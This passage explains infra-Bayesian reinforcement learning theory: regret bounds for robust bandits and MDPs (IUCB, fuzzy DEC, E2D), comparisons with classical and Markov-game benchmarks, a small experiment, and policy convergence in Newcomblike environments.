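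The agent usually needs to observe more than its reward. If the only outcome is a reward between −1 and 1, a linear equation either determines the expected reward, as in an ordinary bandit, or does not constrain it.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), is optimistic about the hypothesis and pessimistic about nature. It works in cycles:

1. Among the hypotheses still in play, it picks the one with the highest maximin value and finds that hypothesis's best arm.
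2. It plays this arm repeatedly and averages the outcomes.
3. It stops when this average is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose parameters are too far from any that fit the average, and starts again.

As with UCRL2, when the agent acts on an optimistic hypothesis, it either earns the reward that the hypothesis predicts or gets evidence against the hypothesis. If nature never does some of the things it is free to do, the agent may not learn that they were possible, but it also avoids the harm they would have caused.

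After T steps, the main part of the regret is

Õ( (R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T ).

The rate is the familiar √T, but R and S have no counterpart in the usual bounds for linear bandits. (S elsewhere means the number of states, so Appel and Kosoy write "sine" for Kosoy's S.)

R measures how unevenly the equations respond to the unknown parameters. In a simple case with one equation, it is at most the largest condition number of the map from parameters to coefficients, which compares the strongest effect of a change in the parameters with the weakest. A large R means that some differences between hypotheses are nearly impossible to detect on most arms. Kosoy constructs a family in which almost every arm leads to the same outcomes whatever the parameters are, and only a narrow range of arms performs well. The agent has to find this range more or less by trial and error. If R is about T^(3/2), the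 range is so narrow that every algorithm has linear regret on some hypothesis.

The sine measures the angle at which the solutions of a hypothesis's equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. For example, the possible expected outcomes might form a disc of radius 1, with a hypothesis as a horizontal line across it. Nature can pick any point on the line inside the disc. If the line passes through the centre, it meets the edge at a right angle and the sine is 1. Moving this line up by 0.01 shortens the segment inside the disc by 0.00005 at each end. A line 0.98 above the centre has a sine of 0.2, and moving it up by 0.01 shortens the segment by 0.058 at each end. When the sine is small, a tiny error in the estimated equations can therefore change the worst expected reward a lot.

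Kosoy shows that the sine can't simply be dropped from the bound, using a family of hypotheses that approach inequalities as the sine approaches zero. In 21 dimensions, regret in this family can grow like T^0.9. Many natural problems avoid this because their sine has a positive lower bound. If a hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, or one conditional probability, the sine is 1. If it fixes the probabilities of n logically independent events, the sine is at least 1/n.

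Regret can also grow logarithmically if a certain gap is positive. Suppose the agent follows a hypothesis under which the best guaranteed expected reward is at least as high as under the true one, but whose best arm is not optimal under the true one. The gap is the smallest distance between the expected outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for this arm. If it is positive, no expected outcome is consistent with both hypotheses, so the agent can detect its mistake after a limited number of tries. The bound covers some repeated two-player zero-sum games. General algorithms for adversarial bandits have no logarithmic guarantee.

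### The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient

IUCB depends on linear equations. Appel and Kosoy instead adapt a general method that Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. The method splits learning into predicting outcomes and choosing actions given those predictions. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures how hard the second problem is. A good choice of actions must either earn nearly as much as the best one or reveal which hypotheses are wrong.

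To say what an action reveals, the method needs a distance between distributions. It uses the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o)·ν(o)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcomes in common. With credal sets, the distance has to depend on direction. Suppose the agent predicts that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5. A hypothesis that allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6 is at distance 0 from this prediction, since nature could be producing exactly these tosses. In the other direction the squared distance is about 0.005, because the hypothesis also allows 0.6. Appel and Kosoy use the first direction and write D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) for the distance from the agent's prediction M̂(a) to the credal set M(a).

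Their version, the fuzzy DEC, is

dec_ε(M̂) = min over p, max over w, of E[max f_M − f_M̂(a)], subject to E[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

The agent chooses p, the probabilities of its actions. An opponent then chooses w, a set of weights on the hypotheses that add up to at most 1. The objective is the expected gap between what the hypotheses guarantee and what the agent expects to earn, and the constraint limits how much the agent's actions would reveal in expectation. Both expectations are over actions drawn from p and sum over the hypotheses with weights w.

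The two hypotheses from the earlier bandit example show how this works. Suppose the arms pay either 1 or 0, and the agent currently predicts averages of 0.6 for the first arm and 0.5 for the second. This fits M₁ but contradicts M₂, which guarantees 0.7 on the second arm. If the agent plays the second arm with probability q, it expects to lose 0.1·q compared with the first arm, and a further 0.1 if M₂ is true. The squared distance from the prediction to M₂ on the second arm is 0.021, so the opponent can give M₂ a weight of at most ε²/(0.021·q). The total is

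0.1·q + 0.1·ε²/(0.021·q).

Its minimum is at q = 6.9·ε. For ε = 0.01, the agent plays the second arm 6.9% of the time and the DEC is 0.014. Both numbers are proportional to ε, and this scaling of the DEC gives a √T rate.

The weights are the "fuzzy" part. The classical version that Appel and Kosoy started from has a sharp cut-off and considers only hypotheses within the allowed distance. In the example, it would ignore M₂ once q exceeded 0.5%. Appel and Kosoy could not bound the regret under hypotheses beyond such a cut-off, so they gave these a reduced weight.

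### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that uses this coefficient is E2D (Estimations to Decisions). At each step:

1. An estimator predicts the distribution of outcomes for every action.
2. E2D computes the action probabilities p that attain the minimum in the fuzzy DEC for the remaining hypotheses, and draws an action from them.
3. After the outcome, it discards every hypothesis whose total distance from the predictions so far exceeds a limit β.

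The limit is chosen so that a true hypothesis stays below it with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = √(β/T), Appel and Kosoy prove that the regret is at most

2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ,

where dec_ε is the coefficient for the least favourable prediction and α limits how far, in total, the predictions overestimate the reward the agent receives.

In classical bandits, accurate predictions of the outcome are also accurate predictions of the reward, so α needs no separate treatment. In the infra-Bayesian setting, a prediction can count as accurate for the outcome and still be wrong about the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its measured error is zero, but it overestimates the reward by 0.1 at every step and can keep the agent from looking for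 a better arm.

### A prediction market with a pessimist

Appel and Kosoy's estimator, RUE (Robust Universal Estimator), solves both problems by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the estimator's predictions. A bettor makes no bet if the odds for the chosen action lie within its credal set, and otherwise bets on the member of the set closest to the odds. RUE sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

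The bettor for M₂ bets on 0.7 when the market odds on the second arm are 0.5. The update rule multiplies its wealth by 1.204 if the arm pays and by 0.796 if it doesn't. If the arm pays 70% of the time, the bettor's wealth grows by about 6% per play on average. Starting with 1/2,000 of the total, it would own the whole market after about 120 plays if the odds never moved. No bettor can own more than the whole market, so the odds have to move towards what M₂ allows. This limits the total distance between the predictions and any true hypothesis. For a finite class of N hypotheses, the limit is β = ln(2N/δ), which doesn't grow with T for fixed δ.

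Excessive optimism needs a bettor of its own. The pessimistic bettor starts with nearly half the total wealth and gains whenever the reward is lower than predicted. Its stakes are small, about 0.8% of its wealth for T = 10,000. It can at most double its wealth, so over 10,000 steps the predictions can exceed the rewards by a total of only about 170, plus an allowance for chance. In general, α grows like √T. (A further bettor with a tiny stake in every outcome prevents division by zero.)

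These constants are small enough for the bound to be useful. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and the fuzzy DEC equals ε. With δ = 1/√T, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.14 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.015 per step over a million. The UCRL2 bound for two states and two actions fell below the largest possible loss only after millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors E2D, because a list of 1,000 hypotheses assumes much more prior knowledge than an MDP with arbitrary transition probabilities.

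For an infinite class, the estimator covers the class with finitely many hypotheses and slightly enlarges their credal sets so that every hypothesis in the class lies within one of the enlarged sets. It then runs the same market on those sets. If the class has finite dimension, which measures how fast the required number of sets grows with precision, β grows only in proportion to that dimension times log T.

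### Upper and lower bounds that don't meet

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret in terms of the fuzzy DEC. It is weaker than the corresponding classical result and leaves a gap. The table shows the growth rates if estimation errors add nothing important:

| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
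| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the second row, over a million steps, the best possible regret lies somewhere between 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants.

Even so, the two bounds together determine which classes have a power-law rate, meaning regret of order T^p for some p below 1. E2D achieves such a rate if the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and there is an estimator whose errors grow more slowly than T^q for some q below 1. No algorithm can achieve one if the DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. A power-law rate is a stricter standard than learnability in the earlier sense, because regret that grows like T/log T has a vanishing average but no power-law rate.

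### Rates for linear bandits and robust MDPs

To get a concrete rate, one bounds the DEC and the estimation error separately and combines them. For linear bandits with credal sets, the DEC is of order (1/sine + 1)·R·√(WZ)·ε, apart from a logarithm, and β is of order Z·log T. Together they give a regret of

Õ( (1/sine + 1) · R · Z · √(WT) ).

IUCB's earlier bound for this setting had Z² in place of Z, so with 100 unknown parameters the new bound is 100 times smaller. Its dependence on Z also matches the best possible rate for ordinary linear bandits.

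The second application has states. A robust MDP assigns a credal set to each state and action, containing the allowed distributions of the reward and the next state. Appel and Kosoy consider episodes of H steps, with finite numbers of states S and actions A, and let the credal sets differ from step to step. They treat a whole episode as one round of a bandit. The "action" is a policy for the episode, and the "outcome" is everything that happens in it. T now counts episodes, and the regret is

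Õ( H√(S³AT) ).

The class of all such robust MDPs is too large for the estimator, so the proof replaces each one with a simpler surrogate. For every step and state, the surrogate specifies one action and sets a lower bound on the average of the reward plus a value assigned to the next state if the agent takes that action. It does not constrain the outcomes of other actions. This bound is the part of an optimality equation that the agent needs to secure the maximin value, and low regret under the surrogate implies low regret under the original.

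An earlier bound by other researchers grows as H²·(SAT²)^(1/3), where one factor of H comes from a different convention for rewards. Ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷·A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

The convention is that the robust MDP is 1-bounded, meaning that nature has some way of choosing from the credal sets that keeps the agent's expected remaining reward in the episode at or below 1, from every step, state and action onwards and under every policy. Nature need not choose this way, so the reward in an individual episode can exceed 1. The maximin value of an episode is still at most 1, and the regret is at most T. For H = 10, S = 10 and A = 2, the new bound drops below the trivial limit of T only after 200,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

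The result also relies on resets. Each episode starts from the same state with the same credal sets available, although Nature's choices may depend on earlier episodes. The bound therefore doesn't apply to agents that act in one long run without resets. For those agents, the theorem on communicating infra-POMDPs establishes learnability but gives no rate.

### Whether a computer can run these algorithms

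E2D must solve an optimization problem over all remaining hypotheses at every step, and Appel and Kosoy don't claim that it is efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has √T regret in episodic robust MDPs. An existing efficient algorithm for two-player games comes close, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's action. The agent can do this in a board game, but there is usually no such action to see when the opponent is nature, which stands for the unpredictable part of the world.

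*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with Õ(√T) regret for a special case of Kosoy's linear bandit setting. In this special case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the expected outcome. The sine must also stay above a known minimum. This special case includes ordinary linear bandits, so no algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

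A simpler algorithm in the same paper, with regret Õ(T^(2/3)), illustrates the approach. IUCB starts with every hypothesis and discards those that the data contradict, whereas Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm gradually learns what nature can do. It keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arms and expected outcomes that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts out tiny, so the agent is optimistic at first, having seen few ways for things to go badly.

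1. The agent looks for an arm for which the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome. If there is one, it chooses that arm in order to learn about it. Otherwise it chooses the arm with the best worst-case reward within the ellipsoid.
2. It plays the chosen arm n times and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Then it repeats the process.

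Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n of them can happen, and each wastes at most one block of n steps. In the other blocks, the loss per step is about 1/√n, the size of the noise in an average of n outcomes. Ignoring dimensions and logarithms, total regret is about n + T/√n, and setting n = T^(2/3) makes the two terms equal. For a million steps, the blocks are 10,000 steps long and both terms are about 10,000.

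Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if its regret has a power-law rate. If sublinear regret were enough, a learner that needs exponential time could still meet the requirement of polynomial running time. It could put off its calculations for an astronomically long time, until it had collected so much data that the time they took was polynomial in the amount of data.

Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of the efficient case are NP-hard, although Kosoy's earlier theorem gives a √T regret bound for a much larger class when computing time is unlimited.

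## How to compare classical and infra-Bayesian guarantees

Classical and infra-Bayesian theory both have algorithms whose regret grows like √T, but they define regret against different benchmarks. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore have zero regret and still earn far less reward than a classical bound would require in the same environment.

### Zero regret and a loss of 0.3 per step

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit with two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets both probabilities anew at every step.

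If the agent's only hypothesis is that these ranges are correct, the maximin value is 0.4, and an agent that always pulls arm 2 has zero regret. But if the true probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 per step compared with an agent that pulls arm 1. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can do even worse, losing 0.5 per step if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 has paid more often for a long time. They consider this correct because the process might lower arm 1's payoff as soon as the agent switches. Each Bayesian agent in their comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and only an agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 would choose arm 1. They point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the probability ranges would also pull arm 2, because it expects 0.5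 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2.

Maximizing the guaranteed reward and minimizing the worst loss against the better arm can require different policies. An agent that pulls arm 1 with probability 0.375 loses at most 0.19 per step on average, but its guaranteed reward falls from 0.4 to 0.36.

A learning agent can do better still if the probabilities stay fixed. Ignoring constants, an adversarial bandit algorithm with regret √(AT) earns about 141 less than the best fixed arm over 10,000 steps. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, it earns about 6,860, compared with 4,000 from always pulling arm 2. Its regret against the maximin value is no larger, so it earns at least 3,860 whatever the process does.

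### Low regret on every hypothesis, failure outside them

The case for infra-Bayesianism depends on environments that no hypothesis fully describes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses deliberately odd policies to show how little a classical bound guarantees in such environments.

Suppose action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0. The agent also observes a bit at every step, and its hypothesis class contains only bandits. It takes Y as long as the observed bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and takes X forever after the first break in the pattern. In a bandit, the pattern soon breaks by chance, so the agent takes Y for at most 2.2 steps on average and has tiny regret throughout the class. But if the true environment alternates forever, the agent always takes Y and its regret grows by 1 at every step.

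With a larger class, the same problem arises on other sequences. A machine with two states can produce the alternating sequence, so an agent that learns all finite communicating POMDPs will handle it. But the agent can still fail in the same way on a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. A number is square-free if no perfect square greater than 1 divides it. Any finite-state machine is extremely unlikely to produce a long initial stretch of this sequence, so failing on it adds almost nothing to the agent's regret in environments from the class.

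This policy is contrived, and training would be unlikely to produce it. The example shows only that low regret on the hypotheses does not rule out such a policy.

### How a partial law helps

Another explanatory post, *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, turns the square-free sequence into a prediction task. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A classical agent with low regret on every finite-state machine might still get every bit wrong.

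An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0 and that nature chooses the others. Nature may choose each free bit after seeing the agent's prediction, so the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of only 1/4. The square-free sequence satisfies this hypothesis, so nature could produce it. An agent that got every bit of the sequence wrong would then earn 0 per step instead of 1/4, so an agent with low regret under the hypothesis must predict at least about a quarter of the sequence correctly.

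More detailed hypotheses give better guarantees. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, the guarantee rises to 1/3. As the hypotheses cover multiples of more squares, the guarantee approaches 39%, the share of positions that are not square-free.

The guarantee doesn't require the agent to get any particular bit right. The agent may predict 1 at every position, which gets 61% of the bits right but every fourth bit wrong. The post expresses a preference for a guarantee that the agent learns the fourth bits, but says that Kosoy cares only about the agent's overall success.

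### When unexplained good luck weakens the guarantee

Even with partial laws, an agent's performance guarantees can fail on sequences where things go better than its hypotheses require. The longer post illustrates this with a hot stove example.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.7 on each sunny day, plus 0.3 on each day that it doesn't touch the stove. Its hypotheses restrict only the probability of sunshine on each day, and these restrictions don't depend on what the agent does. The agent touches the stove every day as long as sunny and rainy days strictly alternate. If they alternate forever, it averages 0.35 per day.

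One hypothesis puts no restriction on the weather, so it guarantees only 0.3, the reward for avoiding the stove when it rains every day. The agent earns more than that, so it has no regret under this hypothesis, although it could have earned 0.65. If a hypothesis rules out days when rain is certain, or days when sunshine is certain, strict alternation is unlikely to last, so the agent also has little regret under that hypothesis.

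Adding the hypothesis that every second day is sunny would solve this problem, because it guarantees 0.65. But the agent needs a suitable hypothesis for every regular source of good luck. A more general hypothesis might require at least one sunny day in every N days. If sunny and rainy spells last 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 days and so on, every hypothesis of this kind is eventually false. Yet at any point, at least half of the days so far have been sunny, so an agent that touches the stove every day still averages at least 0.35.

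Restricting the average over the agent's whole discounted life instead doesn't work, according to the post, because a hypothesis can depend on γ. Under one such hypothesis, the stove burns the agent for half of its life and then turns things to gold. The agent would have to give up a fixed share of its life to test this, however long it lived. If the hypothesis involved a fixed number of burns, such as a million, the share needed for the test would tend to 0 as γ tended to 1.

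A commenter on the post argues that touching the stove can be legitimate exploration, and that a natural algorithm would do it only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. The author answers that the agent in the example has already burned its hand many times, and a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee that it has learned not to touch the stove. The commenter is defending the algorithms researchers would likely use, while the example concerns what the regret bound alone implies.

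### Promises in Morse code

Requiring Bayes-optimality rules out some of these failures. Suppose a classical agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. Then a Bayes-optimal policy never takes an action if another would give more reward whatever the agent observes.

An agent without this certainty can fall for false promises. Suppose the pattern of sunny and rainy days spells out a message in Morse code by day t: "Touch the stove every day until day 2t, and every day from then until day 10t will be sunny." The promise is false, and on day 2t a new message appears with another promise like it. The agent's prior gives relatively high probability to hypotheses in which one particular promise is true, and almost none to such messages appearing otherwise. Each broken promise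 refutes only one of these hypotheses, so the agent can fall for the next promise too.

If the agent always gives the latest promise a probability of 1/2 and otherwise expects half of the days to be sunny, it obeys every message that arrives during the first 45% of its 1/(1 − γ)-day lifespan. Its normalized regret is at least 0.1, even as γ tends to 1. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, because every promised effect ends after a finite time. Its hypothesis class can therefore be learnable, but the environment with the false messages is not in it.

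An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake. If nature were free to choose the weather, it could make every day rainy instead of sending messages. The agent may therefore conclude that some law forces nature to send the messages and make them true. This again requires a prior with no plausible laws under which the messages are false.

A prior that favours simple hypotheses might help both kinds of agent. The post cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers all computable sequences and gives simpler ones more weight. If every even bit is 1, the method learns to predict the even bits even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. It is not known whether the method also learns the right probability when the even bits are random. Classical Bayesian agents can therefore learn some partial regularities, but Solomonoff induction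 is uncomputable. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead have "every even bit is 1" as a single hypothesis.

### Adding an error term to a classical bound

Classical theory also has ways to handle a wrong model. Appel and Kosoy describe bounds that add a linear term to regret, with a coefficient that depends on how far the true environment is from the agent's models.

Suppose a model says that an arm gives an average reward of 0.7, but its true average varies between 0.69 and 0.71. A classical bound with an error term might allow a regret of √T + 0.01T against 0.7. That is 200 over 10,000 steps and 11,000 over a million, so the regret allowed per step never falls below 0.01. An infra-Bayesian bound for a hypothesis with the range from 0.69 to 0.71 could instead allow a regret of √T against 0.69. Both bounds guarantee a total reward of 0.69T − √T. The infra-Bayesian bound has no linear term because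 its benchmark already includes the error.

Classical and infra-Bayesian guarantees differ more when a model is wrong in only a few places. Appel and Kosoy note that bounds with error terms typically require a good approximation in every state. If a delivery robot's map is accurate to within 1% except on one flooded street, where anything can happen, the largest error may be 100%, which makes the bound useless. A credal set can leave the outcomes on that street unrestricted and still guarantee a good reward for driving around it.

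### Why hindsight can be too demanding

Another classical approach lets the environment change arbitrarily and compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. This works for bandits, and also for episodic MDPs where the rewards change but the transition probabilities stay fixed. When the transitions can change too, regret against this benchmark is subject to the exponential lower bound that led Appel and Kosoy to use the maximin value instead.

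*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on regret in Markov games, which are MDPs where an opponent's actions also affect rewards and transitions. The agent doesn't see the opponent's actions. For K episodes of H steps each, there are games in which every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times the smaller of √(2^H·K) and K.

The proof uses a game with a fixed secret string of H bits. At each step, the correct action depends on the next secret bit and on which of two states the agent is in. The opponent scrambles the transitions with a new random string in every episode, so they contain no information about the secret bits. The agent can learn whether its actions were right only from the reward at the end, and one wrong action is enough to miss the high reward. Learning the secret is therefore as hard as finding the best of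 2^H arms. With H = 20, regret against a policy chosen in hindsight, which can use the right bits from the start, grows linearly for about a million episodes, ignoring constants.

In other games there is nothing to learn. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) considers an opponent that plays H random bits in each episode, where the agent gets a reward of 1 if it matches the last bit. Any agent averages 1/2 per episode. But if there are few episodes, the first H − 1 bits usually identify an episode uniquely, so a policy chosen in hindsight can "predict" the last bit by memorizing it. Regret against the best such policy is at least a quarter of the number of episodes until that number reaches 2^(H−2), which is 262,144 for H = 20.

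### Benchmarks between maximin and hindsight

Tian and colleagues instead use the Nash value, the highest average reward that the agent can guarantee if neither player sees the other's action before choosing. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order K^(2/3) against this value, however many actions the opponent has.

Appel and Kosoy's √K bound is for robust MDPs, where nature may respond to the agent's action, so it doesn't settle whether a better rate is possible here. Suppose the agent and its opponent each choose heads or tails, and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The Nash value is 1/2, which the agent can guarantee by tossing a coin. If the opponent can see the result before choosing, the agent can guarantee only 0. Measured against that value, always choosing heads gives zero regret even against an opponent who always chooses tails.

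*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding benchmark, the empirical Nash value. It assumes that in each state the opponent may use only the policies it used there in some episode. If the opponent never changes its policy, the empirical Nash value is the reward of the best response to that policy. The paper's algorithm has regret of order √K over K episodes in that case and K^(2/3) in the worst case.

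In a later paper, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) achieve √K regret against every opponent and show why their earlier method can't. That method estimates the value of later states from past averages, which react too slowly when the opponent changes. For example, if a state causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 for the next 10,000, its running average is still only 0.01 at the end. The new algorithm avoids this problem by comparing many candidate tables of future losses, but the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states. With two states at each of ten steps and 1,000 episodes, there are about 10^65 tables.

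The next table compares the benchmarks in three situations. In the first, the success rates of arms 1 and 2 are always 0.7 and 0.4. In the second, they alternate between this pair and 0.3 and 0.8. In the third, the opponent in the coin game always chooses heads. The rates in the final column are for episodic games in which the agent doesn't see the opponent's actions.

| Benchmark | Fixed arms | Alternating arms | Coin game | Regret over K episodes |
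|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value if nature sees the action | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | √K, no efficient algorithm known |
| Nash value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | K^(2/3) efficiently, √K inefficiently |
| Empirical Nash value | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1 | K^(2/3) efficiently, √K inefficiently |
| Best fixed policy in hindsight | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | can be linear until K is about 2^H |

### A first experiment with infra-Bayesian agents

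Aryal and colleagues also implemented a learning agent for small problems without states and presented it in a workshop paper. When they gave it precise hypotheses in four ordinary bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

The main learning experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but it doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and instead prepares for the worst case. The experiment measures regret against the best policy in the true world.

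| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% risky worlds | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These numbers match runs of 100 steps with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Each pull of the dangerous arm then has an expected loss of 9.6, which implies that the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulls it more than 60 times. Switching to Thompson sampling hardly helps the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret is still 595.2.

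The comparison depends heavily on how wrong the prior is. Once a greedy Bayesian agent knows which arm pays more often, it avoids that arm if it assigns more than a 4% probability to the world being risky. The experiment used a prior of 1%, but a moderately cautious prior would also have led to the safer choice.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Its caution helps in the rare risky world, but not enough to make up for those pulls. The greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior loses only about 7 per run on average, even including the catastrophes.

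Aryal and colleagues call the dangerous arm a "trap", but after a catastrophe the agent can still choose either arm and earn as much per step as before. The experiment therefore doesn't test environments where mistakes are permanent. The researchers also describe their regret bounds as linear, so the results don't demonstrate the sublinear regret against the maximin value that the theory guarantees.

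### What each theory assumes

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but still needs good hypotheses. The hypothesis "nature can do anything" is always true, so any class that contains it has a true member, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The table shows what the main results require.

| Result | Realizability | Fixed dynamics | Protection from traps | Efficient algorithm |
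|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | The environment is an MDP with the given states and actions | Required | Every state is reachable | Yes |
| Thompson sampling in general environments | The environment is in a countable class | Not required, but a hypothesis must describe every change | Recoverability | Not for all computable environments |
| Adversarial bandits | Only the actions and the range of rewards must be known | Not required | No lasting effects | Yes, with few arms |
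| Markov games with a hidden opponent | The rules and states of the game are fixed | Opponent may change its policy | Resets | Yes for K^(2/3), none known for √K |
| Communicating infra-POMDPs | At least one partial hypothesis is true | Nature may vary within the hypothesis | The agent can reach every state whatever nature does | Not part of the theorem |
| E2D in robust MDPs | At least one partial hypothesis is true | Nature may vary within the hypothesis | Resets | None known for √T |
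| Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandits | At least one set of linear equations is true | Nature may vary within the equations | No lasting effects | Yes |

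## Whether a learning agent settles on a stable policy

An agent can have low regret without ever settling on a policy. This does little harm in a fixed environment. When people or other programs react to the agent's policy, many common agents cannot settle on one, and those that do may settle on a policy that earns much less reward than the best one.

### Low regret while the policy keeps changing

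Suppose both arms of a bandit give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. An agent that switches arms every day has no regret, although its policy never converges.

The policy can also keep changing when one arm is better. IMED-RL, for example, occasionally returns to the worse arm, arm 2, however long it runs. It chooses each action by applying a fixed rule to its data, so its policy is "pull arm 2" on those steps and "pull arm 1" on all others. This sequence of policies never converges, but regret grows only like log T. An agent that pulled arm 2 at random, with a probability shrinking like 1/t, could have similar regret and a policy that converges.

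Convergence doesn't guarantee low regret either. In the bandit where the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, an agent might pull each arm ten times and then stay with whichever paid more often. It settles after 20 steps, but about a third of the time it settles on the worse arm, and its regret then grows by 0.1 per step forever.

The best-known convergence theorem concerns Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it updates

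Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′,a′)),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and α is the learning rate. In a fixed finite MDP with bounded rewards, the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under two conditions. The agent must take every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth try satisfies this. A constant rate of 0.1 doesn't, and the estimate for an arm that pays 1 half of the time then keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.11, more than the gap between the two arms.

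The theorem concerns the agent's estimates, not its behaviour. An agent that always acts at random learns the right values but never uses them to choose an action. The ε-greedy agent is a common compromise. It takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another. With ε fixed at 0.1, it loses 0.01 per step on average in the two-armed bandit, or 10,000 over a million steps. Its regret can be sublinear only if it explores less and less often but never stops exploring.

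The agent must also observe the state. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) points out that hidden states make the errors in successive updates correlated, so the standard convergence results are hard to apply.

### Environments that react to the policy

Suppose a company tests a self-driving car by randomly assigning it careful or aggressive driving each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving gets better results. The company then deploys thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars always yield and start cutting them off. Journeys take longer than expected from the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

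*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce Newcomblike decision processes. Like an ordinary MDP, such a process has finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor. But the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and action. The environment can therefore react to how likely the agent was to take an action, even if the agent didn't take it.

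Most of Bell and colleagues' results are for continuous processes, where a small change in the action probabilities has only a small effect on rewards and transitions. They consider this realistic because someone who has the agent's code may be unable to calculate its exact action probabilities, but can estimate them by running the code many times, and such estimates change gradually with the policy.

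### Ratifiable policies

Let q_π(a|s) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, when the environment has responded to π. Bell and colleagues call π **strongly ratifiable** if, in every state considered, each action that π takes with positive probability maximizes q_π. The idea comes from philosophical decision theory, where ratificationists hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects still looks best given that the agent has made that decision.

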